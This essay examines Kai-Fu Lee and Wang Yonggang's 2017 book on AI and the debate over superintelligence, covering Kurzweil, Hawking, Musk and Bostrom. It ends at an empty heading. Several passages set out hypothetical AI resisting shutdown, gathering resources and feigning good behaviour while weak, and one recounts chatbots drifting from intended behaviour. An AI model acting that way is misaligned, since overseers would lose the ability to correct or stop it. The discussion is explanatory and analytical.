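# Superintelligence and AI threats in Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Yonggang's 人工智能 (2017)

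## The book and its division of AI into weak, strong and super

*人工智能* ("Artificial Intelligence") is a popular Chinese introduction to AI by Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Yonggang. It came out in May 2017, when AI had become an everyday topic of conversation in China. The subtitle describes it as Lee's account of how AI will reshape the future of individuals, business and society.

Much of the public debate in those years was about whether machines would remain tools with one skill each, come to match people in every kind of intellectual work, or far surpass them. Chinese writers call these three levels 弱人工智能 (weak AI), 强人工智能 (strong AI) and 超人工智能 (literally "super AI", in English usually superintelligence). How worried one should be about AI depends a good deal on how far apart the levels are and whether each leads to the next.

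### Authors, contents and readers

Lee earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. He was an executive at Apple, Microsoft and Google, where he was president of Google China, and then founded the investment firm Sinovation Ventures (创新工场). In 2017 he also headed the firm's AI institute. Wang, a former software engineer at Google, later became the institute's executive head. Lee wrote as both a trained researcher and an investor in AI, and both roles are relevant when he plays down its more distant dangers.

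Xing (2017), in the China Daily article *Shaping a smart world*, credits the book's forecasts to Lee and Wang jointly. They expect AI to take over about half of the jobs people held at the time, those that need less than five seconds of thought, and at least half of all people to find new work alongside machines. Lee named self-driving cars, finance, machine translation and computer-aided diagnosis as the most promising fields. One chapter of the book covers what AI cannot do.

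The blurb is for readers who have heard of AI but are unsure what it is. Its questions are whether we really know what AI is, whether we are ready to develop alongside it, and how to plan for the years ahead. The Taiwan edition, 人工智慧來了 ("AI Has Arrived"), which library catalogues list as *Ren gong zhi hui lai le* (2017), appeared in a business and management series. It has 383 pages, including fifteen pages of references at the end.

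In April 2017 Robin Li (Li Yanhong), founder of the search company Baidu, published a book on the same theme as Lee and Wang's, which Xing found heavier on technical terms and company products. The same month, Science and Technology Daily's *人工智能专家如何看待人类与机器的未来* (2017) recommended several translated books by AI experts and warned that anyone still ignorant of AI really would lose their place to a machine.

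### The AlphaGo matches

The newspaper traced this interest to a match of the board game Go. From 9 to 15 March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against the Korean champion Lee Sedol and won four. According to *奇点降临* (2016) ("The Singularity Arrives"), an article in the Chinese journal 科技导报, the Chinese players Nie Weiping and Ke Jie had both publicly predicted an easy win for Lee. Tian (2016), in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo*, wrote that many people had expected programs to need another 10 to 30 years to catch up with top professionals.

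A stronger version called Master then beat Ke, Nie and other leading players in fast games online. *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* (2017), in the same journal, reported that by April 2017 the public had largely switched its bets to the machine. Ke Jie played AlphaGo in the last week of May and lost all three games.

In his later book *AI Superpowers*, excerpted in TVO's *China's Sputnik moment*, Lee calls the Ke match China's "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one that the first Soviet satellite gave the United States in 1957. The label may suit the government's reaction, but public interest in AI had grown a year earlier. Newspapers and publishers had been busy with AI since the Seoul match, and booksellers date Lee and Wang's own book to 1 May, three weeks before the Ke match.

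### Weak AI

Many Chinese readers had already met the three terms in a dramatic form before Lee and Wang Yonggang's book appeared. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay on the road to superintelligence, and within weeks a Chinese translation was circulating widely on the messaging service WeChat. Wang Weilian (2015), an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") of the essay's wild speculation and hand-drawn charts without real data, and counted 超人工智能 among its alarming words.

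Xing's article does not discuss the three grades. In general use, which may differ from Lee and Wang's wording, weak AI (also called narrow AI in English) means AI that works only within a limited task or domain. "Weak" refers to breadth, so a weak system can still be extremely good at the one thing it does.

Lee gave a description that closely fits this in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2017), a New York Times essay published in June 2017. He explained that AI at the time took in a large amount of information from one domain and used it to decide a particular case in pursuit of a fixed goal. His example was a program that uses data on past loan repayments to decide whether an applicant should get a loan, with the goal of maximising the lender's profit, which requires no understanding of what money is for.

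Other products of the period fit the same description. The Chinese internet company Tencent had a program, Dreamwriter, that produced news items faster than reporters could, as *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017) noted. The Nation's *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (2016) explained that Apple's voice assistant Siri could handle only a limited range of questions because it compared what the user said with commands already in its memory. Zhu Shiqi (2016), reporting for the news site ifeng on the day of AlphaGo's first win, quoted a comment that such systems continue what people have always done, which is to make tools that outdo them in some respect and free them for harder things.

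### Why AlphaGo counts as weak

AlphaGo plays Go better than any human being, and it may seem perverse to call it weak. The reason lies in how it works. DeepMind described the program in the journal *Nature* in January 2016, a little over a month before the Seoul match, and its main parts were these:

- A "policy network" learned to guess the next move from about 30 million positions in games by strong human players. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.
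- A "value network" learned to estimate, from a position on the board, which side would win.
- A search procedure used both networks to try out promising lines of play, and chose the move to which it had kept returning most often.

All these parts are specific to Go. The input is a position on a 19-by-19 board, the output is a move, and the only measure of success is winning. The program cannot take in a chess position or a question about the weather, and more practice would only have made it better at Go.

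*奇点降临* argues, to the contrary, that the real threshold comes when a program can produce a program more powerful than itself. It holds that deep learning has come close to this threshold or already passed it, and that AlphaGo is therefore a new species that evolves on its own. This is partly right, since AlphaGo did get stronger by playing itself, but only the numerical settings of its networks changed. AlphaGo could not alter the design of the networks, the learning procedure or the goal, all of which DeepMind's engineers had chosen. The article concedes that the basic learning mechanism had not improved much.

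The border of weak AI is less sharp than the example suggests. In December 2017, too late for the book, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It still needed separate training for each game, so each trained system was as narrow as before, but the method was more general than AlphaGo's. Breadth comes in degrees, and a two-way split between weak and strong AI leaves a wide range within "weak".

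### Strong AI, as ability or as mind

"Strong AI" has two meanings, and writers often switch between them. The more common one is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do, which English writers usually call artificial general intelligence. This meaning concerns performance, so one could test for it by giving the machine every kind of job and looking at the results.

The American philosopher John Searle meant something else by "strong AI" when he introduced the term in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He used it for the claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind and literally understands things. Weak AI was the more modest claim that computers are useful for studying the mind. He rejected the strong claim with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and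 he follows the rules, identifying characters only by their shapes, to pass back answers in Chinese. The answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that the man is doing what a computer does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

Critics have replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rules and room. The dispute is about whether there is a mind behind the answers, not how good the answers are. A machine could do all human work without having a mind, and a machine with some dim experience might not be good at much.

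The older meaning of "strong AI" is still in use in China. In *Theory of Cognitive Relativity*, Li (2024) argues that AI is strong only if it is conscious, and so calls it a misunderstanding to expect strong AI soon because of impressive performance.

In 2017, Lee himself mixed general ability with consciousness. His New York Times essay described "general" AI as self-aware programs with common sense and knowledge in several domains, able to feel and express emotions. According to Xing's summary, the book's chapter on the limits of AI also puts self-consciousness alongside reasoning across different fields. This suggests that Lee thought of general ability and consciousness as arriving together, though it doesn't prove that the book makes consciousness part of its definition of strong AI.

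This matters for the argument about danger. A speech that University of Hong Kong (2017) printed that autumn emphasized that AlphaGo felt no joy on beating Ke Jie and had no wish to stay alive. Both points are true, but AlphaGo is weak in ability because it can only play Go, and enjoying its wins would not change that. A machine that could do any office job but felt no joy would fall short of Lee's description of general AI, yet it would put as many people out of work as one that felt joy.

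### Superintelligence

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name: an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. This excludes machines that are only as clever as a talented person, and programs such as AlphaGo that excel in a single domain. Bostrom's own example of such a program was Deep Fritz, which excels only at chess.

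Bostrom also expressly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, whereas Lee pictured general AI as self-aware and feeling. If superintelligence is the next stage after such a machine, doubts about machine feeling are also doubts about superintelligence. But Bostrom's definition doesn't require feeling. Lee could therefore be right about AlphaGo's lack of emotion without answering Bostrom's case for danger, which rests on what a machine could do.

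The line between strong and super is also hard to draw in practice. A machine with every human ability would presumably keep the advantages computers already have in arithmetic, memory and Go, so it would already be ahead of people in some fields when it matched them in the last one. Writers of the time often conflated the two. Wang Weilian, explaining the singularity, describes machines surpassing human intelligence at the moment they reach strong AI. Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*, says Bostrom expects superintelligence by 2040 or 2050 based on his polls of researchers, but the poll question Bostrom cited was about human-level machine intelligence.

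### Steps on one ladder?

In the talk that Haas reports, Bostrom placed the village idiot and Albert Einstein close together on one scale of intelligence, with room for machines far beyond both. Yang Qingfeng (2025), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, objects to this way of thinking in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*. Yang calls it the continuity view, in which narrow AI grows step by step into general AI and then superintelligence, becoming a better tool at each step but remaining a tool. Yang compares the real course of development to a rock that is cracked but not quite broken apart, and finds three cracks: AI turns from a tool into an agent, it becomes a knower in its own right with experience that no human body has had, and its arrival changes the conditions under which human beings exist.

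The evidence for the crack between tool and agent is thin. Yang relies on RT-2, a DeepMind system for controlling robots that could work out which object to use as a makeshift hammer, and takes this as a degree of subjecthood. It is good evidence that a robot can generalise beyond its training, but very weak evidence that the robot is a subject. Yang does say that the paper is philosophical speculation about future possibilities.

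The grades rank systems by how much they can do and how well. Such a ranking is compatible with sudden changes in kind, even if technical progress is like bubbles bursting in boiling water, as Yang says. This answers much of the objection, but using more than one scale is a better remedy. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, rates performance and generality separately, so AlphaGo rates very high on performance but is still classed as narrow. The paper puts autonomy on a further scale, from tool through consultant and collaborator up to independent agent. Yang's turn from tool to agent belongs on that scale, and it could happen well before a machine is superintelligent.

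The division into grades doesn't justify inferring how stronger AI will behave from how weak AI behaves. Yang's best example is switching a machine off. People can throw a tool away without explaining themselves to it, but an agent might copy itself elsewhere or try to talk people out of switching it off. The Hong Kong speaker observed that when Google shut AlphaGo down, it was gone, but that was because AlphaGo could only choose moves in Go. Claiming the same of a machine with a wider range of action would require a separate argument.

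## The singularity and the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

People who feared a machine with a wider range of action than AlphaGo usually explained how it would arise by referring to the singularity (奇点), a supposed point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In 1993 the American science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would then end. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which dates the singularity to 2045, a year printed on the cover of the Chinese edition.

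### The argument step by step

The argument makes four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Technical progress accelerates, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. By his reckoning, progress in 2000 ran at five times the average rate of the twentieth century, and the twenty-first century will bring a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.
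2. Computers soon become powerful enough to do what a human brain does, and strong AI follows. Kurzweil expected this by 2029.
3. A machine that can do all human intellectual work can also do AI research. It improves its own design, and the improved version is better at making further improvements. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".
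4. The passage from strong AI to superintelligence is therefore short.

Kurzweil's main evidence is the falling price of computing power, which he traced through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical machines to chips. This supports the first claim well, at least for computers, but supports the second much less, because a fast computer still needs the right program. Kurzweil thought researchers would find that program by studying the brain.

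For the last two claims, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a simple formula. If *I* is the intelligence of a system, *D* the skilled effort that goes into improving it and *R* the difficulty of improving it, then

d*I*/d*t* = *D*/*R*

Suppose the machine improves itself, so that *D* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* falls as the machine becomes more intelligent, intelligence grows even faster and may, mathematically, become infinite at a definite date. But if *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the machine improves at a steady pace. Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, which also depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out. In 2017 nobody had good data on that.

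Bostrom pictures a scale of intelligence that extends far beyond Einstein, which is a fair reason to doubt that human ability is a natural limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, argued along the same lines. Neither argument helps much in estimating how fast a machine would pass the human level.

Forecasts of how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI reached China in garbled form. Bostrom's poll of researchers had asked how likely superintelligence was within two years of human-level AI and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%, so thirty years was not an upper limit. But in 2015 Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said that some people expected the passage from strong AI to superintelligence to take two years and that the longest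 forecast was thirty.

### Tim Urban on WeChat and Wang Weilian's reply

Most Chinese readers learned of the argument through Tim Urban's essay rather than Kurzweil's thick book. The title of the WeChat translation called it the strongest case yet that AI was reaching the singularity. Urban concluded that the birth of a superintelligence would be like an all-powerful god coming down to Earth, and that the only question then would be whether the god was kind.

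Wang Weilian replied in a Chinese computing journal in June 2015 and asked in his title whether singularity theory was science or junk science. He measured it against the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory, which requires a well-supported explanation built on facts, laws and tested hypotheses. He wrote that singularity theory had no exact mathematical statement or proof, no testable measure and no repeatable experiments. He added that mainstream AI researchers had never accepted it and that it had produced no useful technology in the ten years since Kurzweil's book.

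This is a good answer to anyone who presents 2045 as a scientific result, but a weaker answer to the warning itself, because nobody can experiment on a machine that doesn't exist yet, and people often have to judge risks before they have a tested theory.

Much of the column is about Kurzweil personally. Wang Weilian found no papers by him in the database of the main international AI association, and pointed out that he sold longevity products and took 250 pills a day in order to live until the singularity. Kurzweil's commercial interest is a reason to distrust his forecast, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't improve its own design. The column is also unfair to him in places. He built a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s, and Google hired him as a director of engineering in 2012.

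The column's reassurance is based on the state of the technology in 2015. Speech recognition failed with children, old people and strong accents, and deep learning had made no breakthrough in reasoning, planning or robotics. Wang Weilian concluded that there was no need at all to worry, and ended with a colleague's joke that the robots' batteries would be flat in twenty minutes. These technical observations were fair, and they are evidence against a takeover within a few years, but they can't settle what would happen over several decades.

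The column also leaves out half of Urban's essay, which drew on Bostrom as well as Kurzweil. Urban told a story about a machine whose only task is to write friendly notes by hand, and it wipes out humanity so that it can write more of them. The story does not depend on a predicted date or on the law of accelerating returns.

### Where the book breaks the chain

Xing describes the chapter on the limits of AI in Lee and Wang Yonggang's book as a list of what AI "cannot possibly achieve": logical deduction and abstraction across different fields, imagination, aesthetic judgement, human emotions and self-consciousness. The chapter is relevant to the singularity and the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, though Xing does not mention any of these in describing the book.

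If that is right, the argument fails at the step from weak to strong AI. Computers may keep getting faster, but no machine will become a general researcher that could redesign itself. However, some items on the list matter more to the argument than others. AI research requires abstraction across fields and probably imagination, but it doesn't obviously require emotions or self-consciousness, so a machine without those last two might still set off an intelligence explosion.

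Lee was more cautious in his New York Times essay that June. Language Log's *The Real Threat of AI* quotes a passage from it in which he calls the singularity interesting but not pressing, and says that such situations may not arise for hundreds of years, "if ever". This doesn't rule the singularity out, so either Xing's summary is stronger than the book's own wording, or Lee softened the claim for American readers. His later *AI Superpowers* is more cautious still. Plus' *AI Superpowers* quotes a passage in which Lee says only that "present" AI capabilities can't create a superintelligence that destroys civilisation, which few of the people he was answering would have disputed.

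Hundreds of years was also much longer than many specialists expected. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) describes a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs within the century but thought the date very hard to predict. Only 29 of the 100 scientists contacted replied, and those who took the subject seriously may have been more likely to do so, but the survey is still better evidence than one investor's estimate.

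### Hawking and the machine that redesigns itself

The physicist Stephen Hawking was probably the best-known person giving warnings, and Chinese newspapers covered his remarks early. In June 2014 Science and Technology Daily reported that he had said on American television that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. The paper compared this to films in which robots rule the world. That December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

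Hawking made the case at length in a video speech to the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) in Beijing in late April 2017, which the Chinese science outlet 知识分子 (2017) printed in English and Chinese. The book went on sale within days of the speech, so it can hardly be a reply to it, but the speech's central lines repeat what he had already told the BBC.

Hawking starts from the premise that a biological brain can achieve nothing fundamentally different from what a computer can. He concludes that computers can in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. AI would then "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. It might also develop a will that conflicted with ours. The Chinese version renders "take off on its own" as "once AI breaks free of its restraints", which sounds more like a rebellion.

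Hawking's premise that there is no essential difference between brain and computer contradicts the book's chapter on limits. If he is right, a machine could in principle achieve everything on Lee and Wang Yonggang's list. He told one questioner that computer victories at chess and Go showed the premise was true, which is poor evidence because a Go program doesn't show that. But the premise doesn't depend on Go. If the brain is a physical system, anyone who says no machine could ever do its work has to explain why.

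The comparison with evolution is weaker. People got from the abacus to AlphaGo through science and better tools, not by evolving, and they would use AI as a tool as well. So the important comparison is between how fast a machine improves itself and how fast people can understand and correct it. Hawking touched on this when he said that existing methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), were not enough to solve the problem of control. He called for more research on it and also discussed self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs.

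Lee asked Hawking the first question, which was how society could restrain the large internet companies. He said they profited from violating users' privacy and used their hoards of data in ways that made it hard for small firms to innovate. Lee noted that Hawking often spoke of restraining AI, but "it's much harder to restrain humans". Hawking replied that he understood that the companies used the data only for statistics, and that any use of personal information should be banned. He added that quantum encryption would help, though the security services would object.

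Lee had a good point about the companies, but he did not address the argument about self-redesign. His own talk at the conference, as Sinovation Ventures (2017) summarised it, was mainly about scientists starting businesses. His later answer, that such things may be centuries away, concerns only timing. Hawking gave no date for the loss of control, though he cited a European Parliament report, according to which AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades.

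Hawking didn't always rank AI first among the threats to humanity. When the musician and investor Hu Haiquan asked him which dangers apart from asteroids could wipe out humanity, Hawking named overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water.

### Musk and the case for acting early

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave his best-known warning in an August 2014 tweet that recommended Bostrom's book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he compared developing AI to summoning a demon and said there should be some regulatory oversight. He added no new explanation of how AI could become dangerous.

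Musk stood out for his urgency and for the money he put into the problem. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reported that he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In December 2015 he helped found the research laboratory OpenAI. In March 2017 the press reported on his new company Neuralink, which was to develop brain implants that would let people keep up with AI. Lee's New York Times essay, by contrast, lists AI turning us into cyborgs among people's fears.

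In a comment that appeared briefly on the website Edge in November 2014, Musk wrote that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. Lee's view that the danger was remote is a direct answer to this estimate. When Musk's quarrel with the Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg revived the subject in summer 2017, Sinovation Ventures quoted Lee as saying that talk of human extinction had no real engineering basis.

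It is a less complete answer to Musk's call for research and oversight. How early to start depends on how far off the danger is and how long the precautions will take, and Lee did not estimate how long they would take.

### Bostrom and the machine without malice

Wang Weilian's complaint that Kurzweil had no scholarly record does not apply to Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence*, and Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, published in the academic journal *Futures*.

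Bostrom's case for danger rests on two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The second is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. A machine with this goal will make more paperclips if it has more energy and materials, if nobody changes its goal and if nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist being stopped, even if it feels no hatred of humans or anything else. It may even behave well while it is weak, since people would otherwise shut it down.

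Yudkowsky made a related point in a 2006 chapter that has also been translated into Chinese. He wrote that hardly anyone would destroy the world on purpose, so the alarming case is someone pressing a button while wrongly believing they know what it does. He thought the greatest danger from AI was that people decide too early that they understand it.

Lee responded to such fears in an interview with the news site Quartz, which Sinovation Ventures published in Chinese. He said that there was nothing to fear because AI had no self-awareness or desires, and its programs required it to be completely objective and to help people create wealth or design better products. *奇点降临* had observed in 2016 that many people thought AI harmless for a similar reason, that it had no self and no free will.

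人工智能 does not address Bostrom's argument. Bostrom fears a program that does exactly what it was coded to do, when the code leaves out something its makers cared about. Such a program does not need desires, just as Lee's own loan program pursued a goal without wanting anything.

There are better objections to Bostrom. AlphaGo had a goal too and never resisted being switched off, so the argument can apply only to a system that understands the wider world, plans ahead and can act on its plans. The argument also doesn't hold for every goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley used a simple mathematical model to show that a machine unsure of what its user wants has a reason to let the user switch it off, since the user's decision is evidence of what the user wants. Bostrom discussed ways of giving machines safer goals, but thought they were hard to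 get right.

The book's chapter on limits engages with Bostrom's argument at one point. If AI could never reason across fields, it could not make the broad plans that the argument requires, and the danger would disappear whatever the machine's goal was. To rely on this reasoning, Lee and Wang Yonggang would need to show that the limit is permanent.

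## Why the book calls superintelligence distant and puts practical concerns first

In his own articles and talks, Lee relied on a weaker claim than a permanent limit. He argued that nobody knew how to give machines the missing abilities, so the danger was far off and other problems came first. The fullest version is from Lee (2018), in *We Are Here To Create*, a piece for the website Edge. It runs roughly like this:

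1. AI as it exists is narrow. Each system learns one task from a large amount of data in one domain.
2. It lacks abilities that people have, such as common sense and reasoning across domains.
3. Nobody knows how to engineer these abilities, and a rapid series of breakthroughs is unlikely.
4. Superintelligence is therefore very far off, if it ever comes.
5. Narrow AI is already good enough to change work and the distribution of wealth.
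6. People should therefore concentrate on the changes that are under way.

Xing's account of the missing abilities and the job forecast comes from the book itself. Lee made the claims about engineering and priorities on his own, mostly in the year after publication, so they can't be attributed to Wang Yonggang.

### The missing abilities

The first ability on the book's list is logical deduction and abstraction across different fields. Lee had seen two earlier approaches to AI stall before reaching it. The American researcher Doug Lenat hired hundreds of people to write down everything a machine would need to know. When Lee visited, Lenat showed him entries listing the colours and petal counts of different flowers. Lee concluded that the world contained too much knowledge to enter by hand. Lee's own doctoral work used statistics instead of rules and trained a system on samples of speech,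 but the improvements levelled off after about a decade. He later blamed a shortage of data and computing power.

Deep learning overcame that shortage, but it needs far more examples than people do. Lee noted that a person can start recognizing people after seeing perhaps hundreds of faces, while a neural network would ideally have billions. He also held that nobody could teach such a system several domains at once. In the New York Times, he gave trial lawyers as an example of people whose work needs creativity, planning and thinking across domains. Lee's account of these limits was fair for the technology in 2017.

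The next two items are imagination and aesthetic judgement. Lee's article for Quartz, which Sinovation Ventures published in Chinese, offers a possible reason for including them: AI is good at optimizing tasks with a clear goal, but it can't create. No rule defines a good novel the way the rules of Go define a win. But AlphaGo learned to recognize promising Go positions from examples, even though nobody had written down a rule for those either. A program could learn from people's ratings of pictures or stories in a similar way, so the lack of a written rule is not much of an obstacle.

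The last two items on the list are human emotions and self-consciousness. Lee expected robots to learn to read people's moods and to imitate feelings, at first for fun and later well enough to arouse some sympathy. He denied only that the feelings would be spontaneous. These two items therefore concern what happens inside a machine, so no test of its performance could prove Lee wrong about them.

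It is unclear whether the book means "not yet" or "never". "Cannot possibly achieve" is Xing's wording, not a quotation from Lee and Wang. Lee's statements elsewhere are closer to "not yet". In Quartz, he wrote that an all-round AI would not appear for decades and perhaps never would. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech in Hong Kong that autumn, he called AI just a tool "for the foreseeable future" (Lee, 2017). On Edge, he supposed that anything was possible in a hundred or a thousand years.

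The news site 环球网 (2017) gave its Chinese readers a firmer version of Lee's New York Times essay. It left out his "if ever" and said that even if AI did come to control people one day, it would be hundreds of years from now.

### One breakthrough in sixty years

AI's missing abilities don't by themselves show that superintelligence is distant, since someone might develop them next year. On Edge, Lee answered this by distinguishing growth in AI's uses from growth in inventions. He said companies were finding new uses for AI at what looked like an exponential rate, but by applying techniques that were already mature. Once they had developed all the uses, progress would have to wait for new inventions. He counted one invention on the scale of deep learning since 1957, and called it ridiculous to think that inventions would grow exponentially.

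GZERO Media's *Will Superintelligent Machines Take Over* makes a similar case and puts the number of huge breakthroughs still needed at 10 or 20 at least. At Lee's rate of one every sixty years, ten would take 600 years. This is about the only way to get hundreds of years from his premises, and it is unreliable. Nobody can estimate a rate from a single event, and AI had far more people and money in 2017 than in most of the preceding sixty years. It is also unclear whether each missing ability needs its own breakthrough.

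Lee's distinction between uses and inventions is still a good objection to taking AlphaGo's rapid improvement as a sign that superintelligence was near. But "no known path" describes what researchers know, which can change quickly. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Similarly, in June 2017, the month of Lee's New York Times essay, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind the large language models that followed.

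### Half of all jobs

The book's practical concerns start with its five-second rule for the half of all jobs that it says AI will take over. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had offered a similar one-second rule in 2016. Such rules fit the technology of the time fairly well, because people recognize a face or a spoken word almost instantly, and programs have plenty of examples of both to learn from.

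The rule is a crude way of counting jobs, though. Most jobs combine quick tasks with slow ones, and a machine that takes over the quick ones may leave the worker with the rest. Some quick judgements are also hard to automate. A nurse can see within five seconds that a patient is frightened, and a plumber can feel at once that a joint is about to fail.

Lee and Wang Yonggang were fairly relaxed about unemployment. Xing quotes the book as saying that it "won't be as serious as many have been worried", because new jobs will replace simple ones. About a month later, writing alone in the New York Times, Lee was much gloomier. He wrote that AI, unlike the Industrial Revolution, would not create new jobs to replace those it eliminated. He expected a "wide-scale decimation of jobs", including those of bank tellers, telemarketers, paralegals, radiologists and drivers.

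The two forecasts are compatible only if the new jobs depend on deliberate policy, which is more or less what Lee proposed. He suggested paying people for "service jobs of love", such as taking an older person to the doctor or mentoring at an orphanage. Governments would tax the companies that profited from AI and pay a basic income to people in need who trained for new work or volunteered. Only the United States and China would have enough successful AI companies to afford this. Other countries might have to depend on them economically, letting American or Chinese companies profit from local users in return for welfare subsidies.

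Lee's timeline varied more than his estimate that AI would replace half of all jobs. At Columbia University in May 2017 he said that AI would turn all financial companies upside down within ten years. On Edge he said it would replace half of all jobs in fifteen or twenty years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* (2018) he said this could take fifteen, twenty or thirty years. By then he also had a better reason for expecting trouble. Earlier technologies, he said, took a century or more to spread, which gave people time to invent new jobs, while AI would allow about one generation. He added that money alone would not solve the problem, because many people find meaning in their work.

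Some of Lee's critics might have called all this a threat too, and the Chinese journal 科技导报 did. It presented his essay as a new kind of warning about AI, one about the balance of world power. It also paraphrased him as saying that AI does not entirely bend to human will, though his English text said only that the changes would not always be for the better.

### The summer of 2017

The dispute between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg gave Lee an occasion to explain why he objected to talk of superintelligence. In July, Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" (Xinhua, *Should we worry about AI?*, 2017). He also called for governments to step in quickly. Zuckerberg then said in a live Facebook broadcast that people who spread such fears were "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding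 of the subject was "limited" (Samuelson, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017).

A few days later, news outlets reported that two Facebook chatbots had invented a language of their own and that the company had shut them down. Sinovation Ventures explained the story to Chinese readers, joking that the bots' English just wasn't very good. A Facebook researcher had said that the company stopped the experiment because it was pointless, not because it was out of control. The bots still used English words such as "balls" and "the", but their training didn't reward correct grammar, so they had drifted into an odd shorthand.

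In the same piece, the firm quoted Lee, who drew on 37 years of working on and investing in AI. He said that too much worry could make the public overlook AI's huge opportunities and neglect more urgent problems. He cited the Chinese saying about picking up a sesame seed and losing a watermelon. The chatbot story supports him to some extent, since a small experiment had made people think of *The Terminator*.

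But Lee had a financial stake in some of the opportunities he wanted people to notice. The Quartz article recommends practical robots over humanlike ones, and one of its examples is a warehouse robot company in which his firm had invested. Lee disclosed that investment, and in the New York Times he also disclosed one in an automated loan company. His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask how much attention superintelligence was really taking from practical concerns. The $10 million that Musk gave for safety research was less than a millionth of the $15 trillion that Lee cited on Edge as the lowest forecast of AI's economic value, though newspaper attention may have been scarcer than money.

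### Does distance justify delay?

Lee's conclusion about priorities also depends on the premise that work on the distant danger can safely wait. If a dangerous machine is *T* years away and the precautions take *P* years to develop, people can wait *T* − *P* years before starting. With a *P* of 30, they can wait 270 years if *T* is 300, but only ten if *T* is 40. If they don't know *T*, they have to consider the chance that it is smaller than *P*.

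Lee's own estimates leave that chance open. They ranged from "hundreds of years, if ever" in June 2017 to decades or perhaps never that summer. Someone who is confident only about the next few decades, and who thinks the problem of control might take that long to solve, would need to start working on it now.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in fifty years. Nobody would wait until the forty-ninth year to start work. He addressed the comparison to colleagues who made much the same argument as Lee. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* likewise defends Bostrom by arguing that his case for starting early does not depend on superintelligence being imminent.

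The asteroid comparison makes the case for early work look stronger than it is, because astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path. In 2017 nobody knew how a superintelligence would work, so Lee could have argued that safety research would mostly be wasted. That objection is serious for detailed engineering but weaker for general questions, such as how a machine can learn what people want or why it might resist being switched off. Researchers can study these questions in simple models and test their ideas on ordinary programs. A modest effort on them would have left plenty of people free to deal with unemployment.

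### Does a machine without desires need watching?

Lee also had a reason for calm that did not depend on when superintelligence might arrive. He had said in Hong Kong and in Quartz that AI had neither self-awareness nor desires. On Edge he connected the two, saying that AI has no self-awareness "and therefore no desire" to dominate anyone.

The inference from self-awareness to desire may be sound if "desire" means a felt longing, but the danger Bostrom described requires only a goal and the ability to plan. In Russell's standard example, a robot resists being switched off only because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

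The Facebook chatbots are a harmless case of the same general problem. Their makers wanted them to bargain in readable English but rewarded them only for the bargaining, so the chatbots learned to bargain without keeping to readable English. Sinovation was right that this was not a rebellion, but it showed that a program with no wishes can still do something its makers didn't intend. The chatbots did no damage because they could only exchange short messages about balls and hats.

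Calling AI a tool also doesn't show that people would keep control of a much more capable program, which is the point in dispute. Lee was describing programs that people fully controlled in 2017, and the word was accurate for those.

### Lee's view and the evidence by 2026

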